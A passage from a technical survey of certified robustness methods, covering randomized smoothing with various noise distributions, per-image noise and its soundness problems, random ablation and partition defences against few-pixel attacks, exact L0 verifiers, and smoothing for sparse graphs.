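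Work on deterministic methods has continued. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) omits CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from its comparison because Lipschitz-based methods, such as SortNet, are the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" there. At 2/255 it reports further gains for ordinary networks trained with a teacher network that resists known attacks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also trains a certifiable network with a teacher and tests it at both radii. Smoothing's narrow lead at 2/255 in 2022 is therefore weak evidence about which approach leads now. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* includes L-infinity curves for CIFAR-10, but they rest on estimated vote shares with no proven error bound, so they don't belong in the table.

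On ImageNet, smoothing looks better, but only at tiny radii. The Gaussian baseline of Zhang and colleagues certifies 29% of images at an L2 radius of 1.5, which converts to an L-infinity radius of 0.99/255. SortNet certified 9.5% at 1/255, but the comparison is rough because its ImageNet images were shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and so contain less detail. The diffusion-based design that Sun and colleagues tested certifies 24.0% at an L2 radius of 2.0, or 1.3/255 in L-infinity. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless reported no non-trivial L-infinity results on ImageNet for either of their methods.

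### Certificates for several norms at once

If Gaussian smoothing certifies an L2 radius R for a d-dimensional input, it also certifies radius R in every Lp norm with p from 1 to 2, and radius R · d^(1/p − 1/2) for any p above 2. These radii all follow from the same L2 ball, so they need no extra samples and hold simultaneously with the same failure probability.

The L2 ball also covers attacks that mix norms. Suppose an attacker shifts every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 and then changes one value by another 0.2. The first change has an L2 length of about 0.22, so the total length is at most 0.42, and a radius of 0.5 covers it.

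Certificates from different kinds of noise do not combine in this way, because each kind defines a different smoothed classifier. A designer can't take the L1 radius from uniform noise and the L-infinity radius from Gaussian noise and claim both for one system. The next table gives the radii for CIFAR-10 at a vote share of 0.9, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1 on each value.

| Noise | L1 radius | L2 radius | L-infinity radius |
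|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.28 | 1.28 | 5.9/255 |
| Uniform | 1.39 | 0.03 | 0.15/255 |

The uniform figures for L2 and L-infinity come from the exact overlap of the two cubes when the attack spreads evenly over all values. At this vote share, the L1 radius for Gaussian noise is 8% smaller than for uniform noise, but the L-infinity radius is forty times as large. In practice the L1 gap is wider, since Yang and colleagues found that uniform noise certified significantly more images than Gaussian noise against L1 attacks.

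Splitting noise has the same weakness as uniform noise. Its certificate bounds the L1 norm of the perturbation, so converting it to L-infinity divides the radius by the input dimension d, whereas converting an L2 certificate divides it by only √d. An L1 radius of 4, the largest in the CIFAR-10 comparison with uniform noise, converts to an L-infinity radius of 0.33/255.

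## Noise found by search and noise that differs between pixels

Nearly all the noise distributions covered so far have a radius formula derived by hand and spread noise equally over the pixel values. For noise with no formula, a computer can estimate the radius and then adjust the noise to enlarge it. The noise can also be larger on some pixels than on others. Papers on both methods report large gains, but some of the largest lack a valid guarantee.

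### Estimating a radius without a formula

*UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022) estimates a certified radius for any continuous noise density and any Lp norm by carrying out the Neyman-Pearson argument numerically.

1. Estimate the vote share p_A from noisy copies of the image, as usual.
2. Pick a candidate change δ and estimate, from sampled likelihood ratios, the lowest share A can have after that change.
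3. Make δ longer or shorter by binary search until that share is one half.
4. Repeat for other directions and keep the smallest Lp size. A particle swarm runs this search, with a group of candidate changes drifting toward the best ones found so far.

Only the first step runs the neural network, and the whole calculation takes less than 10 seconds per image.

A certificate must hold in the worst direction, so if a search misses that direction, the reported radius is too large. For Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a vote share of 0.9, the true L1 radius is 1.14, because the worst attack changes a single value. A search on CIFAR-10 that tried only changes spread evenly over all 3,072 values would report a radius of about 50. Hong and colleagues avoid this by starting the swarm from single-value changes or, for L-infinity, from equal changes to every value, which earlier theory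 had identified as the worst cases for symmetric noise. For noise without such symmetry, Hong and colleagues recommend more particles and iterations, which may help but do not guarantee that the search finds the worst direction.

The likelihood ratios add a sampling error. The confidence calculation in *UniCR* allows each estimated probability to be wrong by up to 0.1, and the algorithm doesn't subtract this margin. For Gaussian noise with σ = 1, lowering the vote share from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the certified radius from 1.28 to 0.84.

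Hong and colleagues concede that their method may not always strictly guarantee certified robustness, but point out that its estimates closely match the known formulas and that no attack they ran at the estimated radius changed a label. The failed attacks are weak evidence that the radius is correct, since real networks seldom behave like the worst-case classifier and would probably also survive attacks somewhat beyond a correct radius. A sound version would need a proven worst direction and a radius reduced to allow for sampling error.

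The estimate is more useful as a check on proofs. Apart from sampling error, any direction the search finds gives an upper limit on the radius that vote shares can certify, while a proof gives a lower limit. The proven radius is tight if the two limits agree, and a gap means that the proof is loose or the search missed the worst direction. Hong and colleagues conclude that the radius Yang and colleagues proved for Pareto noise is loose, which assumes that the search found the worst direction.

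### Tuning the noise

Because a certified radius can be computed for any noise density, the density can be optimized. Hong and colleagues drew the noise for each input value from a density proportional to exp(−|z/α|^β). This is Laplace noise when β = 1 and Gaussian noise when β = 2, and a smaller β gives a sharper peak and heavier tails. They trained a separate network on MNIST handwritten digits for each β and scored it by the area under its curve of certified accuracy against radius, taking the best noise level at each radius.

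| Attack | β = 0.75 | β = 1 (Laplace) | β = 2 (Gaussian) | β = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2.835 | 2.745 | 2.262 | 2.221 |
| L2 | 1.037 | 1.595 | 2.198 | 2.208 |
| L-infinity | 0.0420 | 0.0641 | 0.0879 | 0.0880 |

They conclude that Laplace noise is not optimal against L1 attacks and that Gaussian noise is not optimal against L2 or L-infinity attacks. The L1 result is plausible because vote shares on MNIST are close to 1, where heavy tails help. The L2 and L-infinity gains over Gaussian noise are below half a percent, measured on 1,000 test images with one network per setting, and are too small to show that β = 2.25 is better.

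A second experiment kept a network trained with Gaussian noise and tuned α and β separately for each test image. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, this raised certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 from 38.6% to 48.4%. On ImageNet, the average L2 radius rose only from 0.95 to 0.98, and among the fifth of images with the largest radii it fell from 2.43 to 2.36. Since α sets the amount of noise, much of the gain may come from choosing a noise level per image rather than from the new shape. Choosing noise per image also creates a soundness problem, which also affects the methods that vary noise between pixels.

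### Why the exponent hardly matters for L2

Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, varied the exponent η in spherically symmetric noise. Their first family has a density proportional to exp(−r^η/(2s^η)), where r is the L2 length of the noise vector and η = 2 gives Gaussian noise. They set the scale s so that the average squared length was the same for every η.

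In high dimension the exponent nearly disappears from the certificate. For Gaussian noise on ImageNet, the squared length lies within 1% of its average more than 99% of the time, and the other members of the family concentrate similarly. The noise is therefore almost a random point on a sphere of radius σ√d, whatever η is. From this Shu and colleagues derive

p_A ≈ Ψ(½ + R/(2σ√d)),

where Ψ is the CDF of the Beta distribution with both parameters equal to (d − 1)/2. The right-hand side is the share of that sphere on one side of a flat cut at distance R from the centre. As d grows it approaches Φ(R/σ), which is the formula of Cohen and colleagues.

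The experimental results are consistent with this. For η values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 was 42.6% on CIFAR-10 and 51.5% or 51.6% on ImageNet. These figures come from double sampling, which also measures the vote share under a second noise distribution, but Shu and colleagues report similar behaviour without it.

The second family multiplies the density by r^(−2k), the same kind of factor that Zhang and colleagues used. With the k that Shu and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10, the length of the noise no longer concentrates. It varies by about 21% of its typical value at η = 2 and about 12% at η = 8, compared with 1.3% for Gaussian noise. Certified accuracy at radius 2.0 was higher when the length varied less, rising from 0.1% at η = 0.25 to 5.5% at η = 2 and 6.6% at η = 8, compared with 6.8% for Gaussian noise. The largest improvement was from 2.2% to 8.6%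 on ImageNet at radius 3.25, where Gaussian noise reached 10.1%.

Linyi Li and colleagues proved in 2022 that double sampling can certify an L2 radius that grows in proportion to √d if the base classifier is always right when the noise is shorter than a threshold near σ√d. This growth would keep the L-infinity radius from shrinking as images get larger. Shu and colleagues extend the proof to noise in this family with exponents below 2, with a radius of at least 0.02σ√d, and find that smaller exponents usually give larger guarantees in theory. In the experiments, however, smaller exponents gave the worst results, which they attribute to real networks not meeting the condition on the base classifier.

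### Stretching the noise

A change of variables extends an existing certificate to noise whose scale differs between pixels, without a new proof. Let z be noise with the same scale at every pixel and a known Lp certificate of radius R, and let the smoothed classifier add Mz to the image, where M is an invertible matrix. If M is diagonal, each diagonal entry is the noise scale of one pixel value.

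Define a new base classifier f'(u) = f(x + Mu). Its votes at u = 0 under the noise z are exactly the votes of f on the copies x + Mz. The ordinary certificate holds for any base classifier, so the winning label of f' survives every shift v with ‖v‖ₚ ≤ R. A shift v in the new coordinates is a change δ = Mv to the image, so the label stays the same for every δ with

‖M⁻¹δ‖ₚ ≤ R.

Adding a constant offset to every noisy copy leaves the region unchanged. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (UCAN) proves the result this way. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, had already derived the same regions for Gaussian and uniform noise by limiting how fast the vote shares can change. The UCAN paper claims that its derivation gives tighter certificates, but the formulas for these two noises are identical.

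For an image with two pixel values, Gaussian noise with scales 1 and 4 and a vote share of 0.84 give R = 1. The certified region is an ellipse that extends 1 in the first direction and 4 in the second, so its area is 4π, four times that of the unit circle. The ordinary L2 radius, which is the shortest distance to the edge, is still 1, because an attacker can leave the region by changing the first value by just over 1.

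ANCER and UCAN also report a volume radius, the radius of the ball with the same volume as the region. It equals R times the geometric mean of the scales, which is √(1 × 4) = 2 in the example. In high dimension, the volume radius can be large even when one value has almost no protection. Suppose 3,071 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image have a noise scale of 1 and the last has a scale of 0.01. The volume radius is 0.9985R, while the ordinary radius is 0.01R. The volume radius measures how much of the surrounding space is safe, which may matter for accidental changes, but it gives no guarantee against a deliberate attacker, who can change only the last value.

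Unequal Gaussian noise gives a larger L2 radius than equal noise at its smallest scale only if the larger scales make the network vote more consistently. Noise with scales 1 and 4, for example, is the same as equal noise of scale 1 plus extra noise on the second value. We can treat the extra noise as part of the base classifier, and the formula of Cohen and colleagues then gives the same radius as equal noise of scale 1 for the same vote share. The votes can become more consistent if the network was trained on noisier images.

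### When the noise depends on the image

The change of variables requires the same M for the clean and the attacked image. A fixed M ensures this, but the best M varies between images, so both methods also choose M for each image. An attacked image may then receive different noise from the clean one, and the proof no longer applies.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can fail. The base classifier returns B between 0.4 and 0.6 and A everywhere else. At x = 0 the system uses σ = 1, A gets 93% of the votes, and the formula certifies A out to a distance of 1.47. At x = 0.5 the system uses σ = 0.02 and nearly every noisy copy lands between 0.4 and 0.6, so the system returns B even though this point is within the distance certified for A.

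A proof that allowed for different noise levels would gain little, because the noise length barely varies for a given σ. On CIFAR-10, raising σ by 10% increases the typical noise length by about eight standard deviations, so the two sets of noisy copies hardly overlap and the votes on one give almost no information about the votes on the other.

Hong and colleagues tune the noise for each image. They acknowledge that the certification might be inaccurate if the input has already been attacked, and they offer no fix. They argue that ordinary smoothing has the same difficulty because p_A also depends on the input. But ordinary smoothing applies the same classifier to every image, so a certificate issued for the clean image also covers the label of the attacked one.

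### ANCER and its memory

For each image, ANCER looks for the noise scales that give the largest volume radius, while requiring the ordinary radius to be at least as large as the best that equal noise could give that image. It starts from that equal noise and runs 100 optimization steps with 100 noise samples each. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 networks that Eiras and colleagues trained with the method of Cohen and colleagues. The averages count misclassified images as zero.

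| | Ordinary L2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Average ordinary radius | Average volume radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal noise | 51% | 27% | 6% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Equal noise, level chosen per image | 62% | 39% | 14% | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| ANCER | 77% | 53% | 17% | 1.45 | 1.77 |

On ImageNet, ANCER raised certified accuracy at an ordinary L2 radius of 1.0 to 62%, from 46% when every pixel had the same noise level, chosen per image. Against L1 attacks, using uniform noise, ANCER's average ordinary radius on ImageNet was almost the same as that baseline's (0.730 compared with 0.729), but its average volume radius was 1.513.

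ANCER addresses the soundness problem by adapting a memory procedure that Alfarra and colleagues proposed for noise that is equal across pixels. It stores the regions it has certified and compares each new input with them. The reported figures are for a strict version that abstains whenever two certified regions overlap. Each query takes longer as the memory grows, so Eiras and colleagues recommend the method for offline use.

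The memory keeps the system's answers consistent with one another, which is a weaker guarantee than an ordinary certificate gives. If the clean image comes first, the system can give a later attacked version the same label. But if the attacked version comes first, the memory holds nothing about the clean image, so the system chooses new noise and may store a region with the wrong label. Eiras and colleagues note that the order of inputs matters but call the effect almost negligible in their results. They measured it on clean test images, whose regions rarely overlap, whereas an attacker would submit images close to one another. Their figures are therefore valid for images that the system has certified before the attacker's version arrives.

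### UCAN without a memory

UCAN does not use the memory. A small neural network, trained together with the classifier, looks at each image and produces a noise scale and an offset for every pixel value. On CIFAR-10, the reported certified accuracy is 77% at an ordinary L2 radius of 1.0 and 65% at 2.25, where the best earlier method in the comparison has 23%. By volume radius the figures are 74% and 57%. On ImageNet at 3.5, UCAN reaches 38% by ordinary radius and 42% by volume, compared with 19% for the best earlier method. For L-infinity attacks of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the reported figure is 70%, compared with SortNet's 40.4%.

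Some of the comparisons are unreliable. The table lists ANCER at 34% on CIFAR-10 for radius 1.0, the lowest of the three results Eiras and colleagues report for different training methods. The baseline figures for Cohen and colleagues on MNIST are identical to those on CIFAR-10, apparently by mistake.

The soundness argument is a bigger problem. In UCAN's theorem, the scales and offsets are calculated from the clean image and stay the same for every attacked version. A deployed system receives only the attacked image, and UCAN's prediction procedure calculates new scales and offsets from that image, so the classifier in the theorem is not the one that would run.

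The offsets make this gap dangerous. Suppose the small network learned to recognise the object in the clean image and add a fixed pattern that encodes its label. With offsets of up to 1 per value, which UCAN allows, the classifier could detect the pattern through heavy noise almost every time, giving a vote share close to 1 and a large certified radius. Yet a tiny change to the image that fooled the small network would make it add the wrong pattern and flip the classifier's answer. The theorem would still hold, because it keeps the pattern fixed when the image changes. UCAN reports that the trained network produces large offsets to compensate for the heavy noise, so its certified accuracies could reflect either this effect or real robustness.

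UCAN also has two versions that use the same noise distribution for every image, and these are sound. One uses a preset pattern with less noise near the centre, and the other learns a single set of scales and offsets for the whole dataset. The preset pattern only slightly improved certified accuracy at a given ordinary radius, and lowered it on CIFAR-10, while the learned noise improved it modestly. Most of the gains from both versions were in the volume of the certified region.

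## Random ablation against changes to a few pixels

An L0 attacker may change only a few pixels but can give each of them any value, which makes additive noise a poor defence. If the attacker turns five pixels of a colour image from black to white, fifteen values change by 1 each, so the change has an L2 size of √15, or about 3.9, and an L1 size of 15. To certify robustness to this change at a vote share of 0.9, Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of 3.0, three times the range from black to white, and uniform noise needs a λ of almost 19. The designer doesn't know which five pixels the attacker will pick, so every pixel gets the same heavy noise.

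Random ablation shows the base classifier a few randomly chosen pixels and hides the rest. The visible pixels keep their exact values, and no change to a hidden pixel can affect the label.

### Keeping k of d pixels

In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) keep k of the d pixels, chosen uniformly at random, mark the rest as missing, and take the usual vote over many such copies of the image.

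If the attacker changes r pixels, the overlap bound Δ is the chance that the random choice includes at least one of them. There are C(d, k) ways to choose k pixels out of d, and C(d − r, k) of them avoid all r changed pixels, so

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k).

As with any overlap bound, the certificate holds if p_A − Δ is above one half.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If each ablated copy keeps k = 45 of them and an attacker changes r = 8, the probability Δ that a copy contains a changed pixel is about 0.378, so the winning label needs more than about 0.878 of the votes for the prediction to be certified. The threshold is 0.557 for one changed pixel, 0.711 for four and 0.980 for eleven. With twelve, even a unanimous vote cannot certify the prediction, because more than half of the copies contain a changed pixel.

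A colour pixel counts as one change even if the attacker alters all three of its channels. Levine and Feizi also give a version of the test that uses the runner-up class, p_A − p_B > 2Δ, but they use the simpler one in their experiments.

When r is much smaller than d, each changed pixel multiplies the share of unaffected copies by about 1 − k/d, so the radius depends on k/d, the fraction of the image that is visible. If a network needed the same number of pixels to recognise an image of any size, the radius would grow in proportion to the image, whereas in the L-infinity case it shrinks as the image grows.

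### Marking pixels as missing, and how many to keep

The classifier must be able to tell a missing pixel from a black one, so Levine and Feizi encode a grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a missing pixel as (0, 0). White becomes (1, 0) and black becomes (0, 1). The pair for a real pixel always sums to 1, so no real pixel is encoded as (0, 0). Colour images get six channels instead of three.

The proof doesn't depend on how missing pixels are encoded, so a poor encoding can reduce accuracy but cannot invalidate a certificate. Filling them with the average pixel value of the training set worked almost as well. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 96.3% and the median certified radius from 8 pixels to 7. The average is a dark grey that few MNIST pixels have, so the network can still distinguish missing pixels from real ones.

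Increasing k, the number of visible pixels, makes the base classifier more accurate but also raises Δ. The table gives the smoothed classifier's accuracy on clean images and its median certified radius, the largest number of changed pixels for which at least half of all test images are both correctly labelled and certified.

| Dataset | Pixels kept (k) | Accuracy | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
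| MNIST (784 pixels) | 15 | 86.1% | 0 |
| | 25 | 93.1% | 5 |
| | 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| | 100 | 98.8% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) | 25 | 68.4% | 6 |
| | 75 | 78.3% | 7 |
| | 150 | 85.2% | 4 |
| ImageNet (50,176 pixels) | 500 | 52.8% | 0 |
| | 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 |
| | 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 |

At k = 100 on MNIST, even a unanimous vote certifies robustness to only 5 changed pixels, so a more accurate network could hardly improve the certificate. On ImageNet with k = 1,000, a unanimous vote certifies 34 pixels, and the median certified radius among correctly labelled images was already 33. For half of those images, the classifier must have labelled at least 98% of the ablated copies correctly, although each copy showed only 2% of the picture. The overall median is only 16 because the classifier mislabelled 39% of the images, which count as having no radius.

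Without smoothing, the same kinds of network reach 93.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.2% on ImageNet, so ablation lowers accuracy by about 15 points on each at the settings with the best radius. Part of the CIFAR-10 drop comes from overfitting. At k = 75 the base classifier labelled 99.3% of ablated training images correctly but only 74.1% of ablated test images. This surprised Levine and Feizi, since training almost never repeats the same choice of pixels. A larger network narrowed the gap by about a point.

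They also attacked the MNIST classifier with a method that uses only its outputs. The median attack changed 31 pixels before the classifier gave a wrong label or abstained, compared with 9 for an unprotected network and 22 for the best earlier defence. The typical digit's true radius therefore lies between 8 pixels, the certified value, and 31. The test covered only 275 images because each query required 10,000 runs of the base classifier.

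### Replacing pixels with random values

At about the same time, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, proposed noise that randomly changes many of an image's values instead of hiding them. Each value stays the same with probability κ, and otherwise changes to one of the other possible levels, all equally likely.

The overlap bound is not exact for this noise, because an attacked value can still appear by chance in a copy of the clean image. Lee and colleagues group the copies by likelihood ratio and add the groups to the worst-case region in order of that ratio. For a single attacked value on the 8-bit scale, with κ = 0.1, this gives three groups.

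| The copy shows | Clean probability | Attacked probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| the clean value | 0.1000 | 0.0035 | 0.035 |
| some other value | 0.8965 | 0.8965 | 1 |
| the attacked value | 0.0035 | 0.1000 | 28 |

The worst base classifier returns A on all the copies in the top row and on part of the middle row. The attack then lowers A's share of the votes by 0.1000 − 0.0035 = 0.0965, so the certificate requires a share above 0.5965.

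With r attacked values, the ratio depends on how many of them show the attacked level minus how many show the clean one. The unattacked values contribute the same factor to both probabilities, which cancels, so there are only 2r + 1 distinct ratios. The paper's algorithm doesn't use this shortcut. It counts the copies in many more groups, using exact integers because ordinary floating-point numbers cannot hold such small probabilities reliably. At ImageNet size this took about four days for each combination of κ and r, but the result can be reused for any network.

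The tight calculation gives a larger certified radius even when Gaussian noise could be used instead. On black-and-white images, adding Gaussian noise and rounding each value back to 0 or 1 produces exactly the random replacement noise. Lee and colleagues certified one MNIST network both ways and got an average radius of 1.8 pixels with the Gaussian formula and 3.5 with their own calculation. The Gaussian radius is smaller because the formula also covers classifiers that use the unrounded values, which this network never receives.

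Certificates based on the vote share miss some digits that are in fact robust. Lee and colleagues tried every possible change of one or two pixels on the same network. The smoothed label was correct and stayed the same under every change for 95.4% of test digits at one pixel and 92.6% at two, while the certificates covered 92.1% and 77.4%.

Similar orderings also work for mixed inputs. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify changes to text tokens and to an image together, using discrete noise on the text and Gaussian noise on the image.

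### Why hiding beat replacing

Levine and Feizi compared random ablation with Lee and colleagues' random replacement. On MNIST, the median certified radius was 8 pixels for ablation and 4 for replacement. On ImageNet, it was 16 for ablation and 1 for replacement. The ImageNet gap is larger than it looks because Lee and colleagues count each colour channel separately, so their radius of 1 covers a change to only one channel of one pixel.

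The difference comes from the base classifier's input, not from the certificates. At κ = 0.1, replacement keeps about 10% of the values and needs a vote share of 0.5965 to certify against one changed value. At the same vote share, ablation could show 9.6% of the values if it hid the colour channels separately. But an ablated copy marks which values are real, while a copy with random replacements mixes one real value with nine false ones and doesn't mark which is which.

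Levine and Feizi calculate that, for ImageNet-sized images, an ablated copy carries about 116,000 bits of information about the original and a randomly replaced copy about 51,000. The calculation treats every pixel value as equally likely and independent of its neighbours. This is far from true of photographs, where a network can often spot a false pixel by comparing it with those around it. The figures therefore illustrate the mechanism but do not predict the gap in accuracy.

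The same calculation gives a similar result for black-and-white digits. To cover eight changed pixels at a vote share of 0.88, ablation can show 45 pixels, which carry 45 bits if pixels are independent and equally likely to be black or white. Replacement can keep each pixel with probability about 0.6 and flip the rest, which leaves about 25 bits in the copy.

Replacement does even worse on colour images. An attacker who changes a pixel changes all three channels, but replacement treats the channels independently. With κ = 0.1, at least one of the three keeps its value in 27% of the copies, and the attack can lower A by about 26 points. With ablation that shows 10% of whole pixels, the attack can lower A by 10 points.

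*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared the methods on 500 images from each dataset, with 100,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.001 throughout. These are the certified accuracies for changes to 1, 3 and 5 whole pixels.

| | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
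| Gaussian noise, converted from L2 | 11.8% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Random replacement | 18.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Random ablation, k = 50 | 70.4% | 67.0% | 61.0% |
| Random ablation, joint confidence bounds | 74.6% | 69.0% | 63.6% |
| **ImageNet** | | | |
| Gaussian noise, converted from L2 | 22.6% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Random replacement | 33.8% | 10.4% | 7.0% |
| Random ablation, k = 1,000 | 60.2% | 59.6% | 58.6% |
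| Random ablation, joint confidence bounds | 63.4% | 61.8% | 60.8% |

The zeros for Gaussian noise at five pixels arise partly because the largest σ in the comparison was 1, which limits the L2 radius to 3.8, just short of the √15 needed for five pixels. More noise would raise this limit, but accuracy was already low at one pixel. The comparison otherwise favours the two methods other than ablation, since each got the best of five noise levels at every radius, while ablation used a single k throughout.

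### Certificates for the top few labels

The joint bounds in the table estimate all the vote shares together, which lets the certificate use the runner-up's share. They account for the whole improvement over the 2019 method. Jia and colleagues also derived a slightly larger radius for ablation from the fact that every vote share is a whole multiple of 1/C(d, k), but found that the gain was negligible for single-label predictions.

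Their main result concerns classifiers that return several labels, as image search services and recommender systems do. The certificate guarantees that the correct label stays among, say, the top three. Considering the other labels one at a time gives a weaker guarantee than necessary, because an attacker must raise three of them above the correct label and has to split the votes it can change among them.

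Suppose four labels have shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, and we want to keep the label with 0.30 in the top three. It drops out only if all three other labels reach its share. An attack can add at most Δ to the combined share of the two weakest, so the lower of them ends with at most (0.25 + Δ)/2. The protected label keeps at least 0.30 − Δ, so it stays in the top three if Δ is below about 0.117. Considering only the label with 0.10 guarantees this only for Δ below 0.10. The full certificate computes a bound using the weakest rival, then the weakest two, and so on, and uses the best one.

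The certified radius is tight for a single label, and for several labels no certificate based on the same vote shares can exceed it by more than one pixel. With five pixels changed, the correct label provably stayed in the top three for 78.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 69.2% of ImageNet images. A Gaussian certificate converted from L2 guaranteed this for 0.4% and 9.0%, respectively.

### A fixed partition instead of random subsets

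Ablation needs many random subsets because it reuses one network for all of them. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) instead divides the pixels once into T non-overlapping groups and trains a separate small model on each, a method called feature partition aggregation. Each pixel belongs to only one group, so changing it can change at most one vote. Each changed vote narrows the winner's lead by at most two, so the certified radius is half the lead, rounded down after a small correction for ties. With 115 models, 60 votes for the winner and 33 for the runner-up certify 13 pixels. All the votes are counted, so the guarantee has no sampling error.

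Many of the models vote for labels that have no chance of winning. A run-off makes use of these wasted votes by keeping only the two leading labels after the first round and having each model vote for whichever of the two it scored higher. An attacker can then succeed either by getting another label into the top two and having it beat the winner there, or by getting two other labels ahead of the winner in the first round. The certified radius is the smaller of the radii certified against these two attacks. The run-off raised the median radius from 11 pixels to 13 on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST.

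| | Median radius | Accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Random ablation, bounds of Jia and colleagues | 10 | 64.7% | 5.4 s |
| Fixed partition with run-off | 13 | 62.4% | 0.007 s |
| **MNIST** | | | |
| Random ablation, bounds of Jia and colleagues | 10 | 93.1% | 0.68 s |
| Fixed partition with run-off | 12 | 87.2% | 0.003 s |

The partition can also trade radius for accuracy. With fewer groups, it matched ablation's median radius of 10 pixels while labelling 75.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At a radius of 24 pixels, the partition certified 41.6% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 37.3% for ablation.

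The gain must come from the votes, since each model can specialise in its own fixed set of pixels and the vote shares are exact. A smaller Δ doesn't explain it. With 115 groups, each CIFAR-10 model sees about nine pixels and r changed pixels can alter up to r/115 of the votes, but random subsets of nine pixels would give a marginally better bound. Hammoudeh and Lowd also spread each model's pixels evenly over the image by giving it every T-th pixel, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 points over random groups. Levine and Feizi's 2022 method also becomes a partition at its L0 limit, but there one network labels all the copies.

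Because each model trains only on its own pixels, the guarantee also covers changes to the training data. If an image is certified at 13 pixels, an attacker who alters the same 13 pixel positions in that image and in every training image still cannot change its predicted label, provided the training labels are intact. Random ablation does not protect against altered training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd have in mind tables whose columns come from different sources, such as a network of weather sensors, where one compromised sensor corrupts its column in every row.

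With 115 groups, the CIFAR-10 models took about ten times as long to train on one machine as the single ablation network. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test on ImageNet, where training takes far more compute, so ablation still has the largest certificates there among these methods.

### Exact verification of small networks

The newest L0 certificates come from exact verifiers, which analyse one ordinary network instead of taking a vote. This is difficult because a 28 by 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, and each pixel in a set can take any value.

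Verifiers avoid listing these cases by bounding the network's scores with linear functions. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) finds the exact minimum of a linear function over all changes to t pixels. The method computes how far each pixel alone could lower the function within its allowed range, then subtracts the t largest drops from the function's value on the clean image. This made CoVerD, the leading exact verifier at the time, 1.2 to 7.1 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks.

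*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem more flexibly. Each subproblem fixes a set of pixels and requires a minimum number of the attacked pixels to lie inside it. If the linear bounds prove a subproblem safe, the verifier discards it. Otherwise it shrinks the set or requires another particular pixel to be attacked, and tries again. An integer-programming solver handles whatever remains. For five changed pixels, the method settled 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, in 75 and 151 seconds on average. The strongest earlier verifier, the improved CoVerD, settled 42.5% and 61.4%.

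These percentages count only candidate cases, so they are not certified accuracies. The tests also used 13 networks and only 10 images from CIFAR-10. For those networks, the proofs are stronger than smoothing's because they cover the network itself, with no vote and no chance of error. But they don't scale as far. An ImageNet picture has about a billion times as many five-pixel sets as an MNIST digit, yet random ablation certifies five pixels there with the same 100,000 network runs it uses on CIFAR-10.

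## Smoothing for graphs, text and sequences

Citation networks, film reviews and program files are discrete data. An attacker adds or removes links, swaps words or inserts bytes, and the natural budget is the number of changes. Randomly replacing or hiding parts of the input works for such data, but both methods need adjusting because most possible links in a network are absent and a text can change length.

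### Noise for sparse graphs

A graph neural network labels the nodes of a network using their attributes and the links between them. In Cora-ML, a standard test set, the nodes are 2,810 scientific papers, the links are citations, and the attributes record which of 2,879 dictionary words appear in each abstract. The links and attributes can be written as a list of zeros and ones. Lee and colleagues' random replacement would flip every entry with the same probability, which would ruin the graph. Only 7,981 of nearly four million pairs of papers are linked, so flipping 1% of the entries would give each paper, on average, about 28 false links on top of its six real ones.

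*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) uses noise that deletes each existing link with probability p₋ and adds each missing link with probability p₊, which can be far smaller. The same noise works for node attributes. The threat model allows at most r_d deletions and r_a additions anywhere in the graph.

As with random replacement, the likelihood ratio depends only on the entries that the attacker changes, and here it depends on how many of them the noise has flipped. All noisy copies therefore fall into r_a + r_d + 1 groups, however large the graph is, and the Neyman-Pearson argument fills the groups in order of likelihood ratio. If the attacker adds one link, for example, there are two groups.

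| The copy shows | Clean probability | Attacked probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| no link | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| the added link | 0.01 | 0.40 | 40 |

The worst base classifier returns A only on copies without the added link, so certification requires a vote share above 0.825. If the attacker deletes a link, a share above 0.697 is enough. For two changes, the thresholds are 0.986 for additions and 0.816 for deletions. Additions are harder to certify because the noise rarely creates a given link, so a copy that contains it is strong evidence of an attack.

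The graph noise depends on the input. Such dependence invalidated some image certificates that choose noise per image, but the graph certificate stays valid because p₊ and p₋ are fixed and the calculation uses the noise that the attacked graph would receive.

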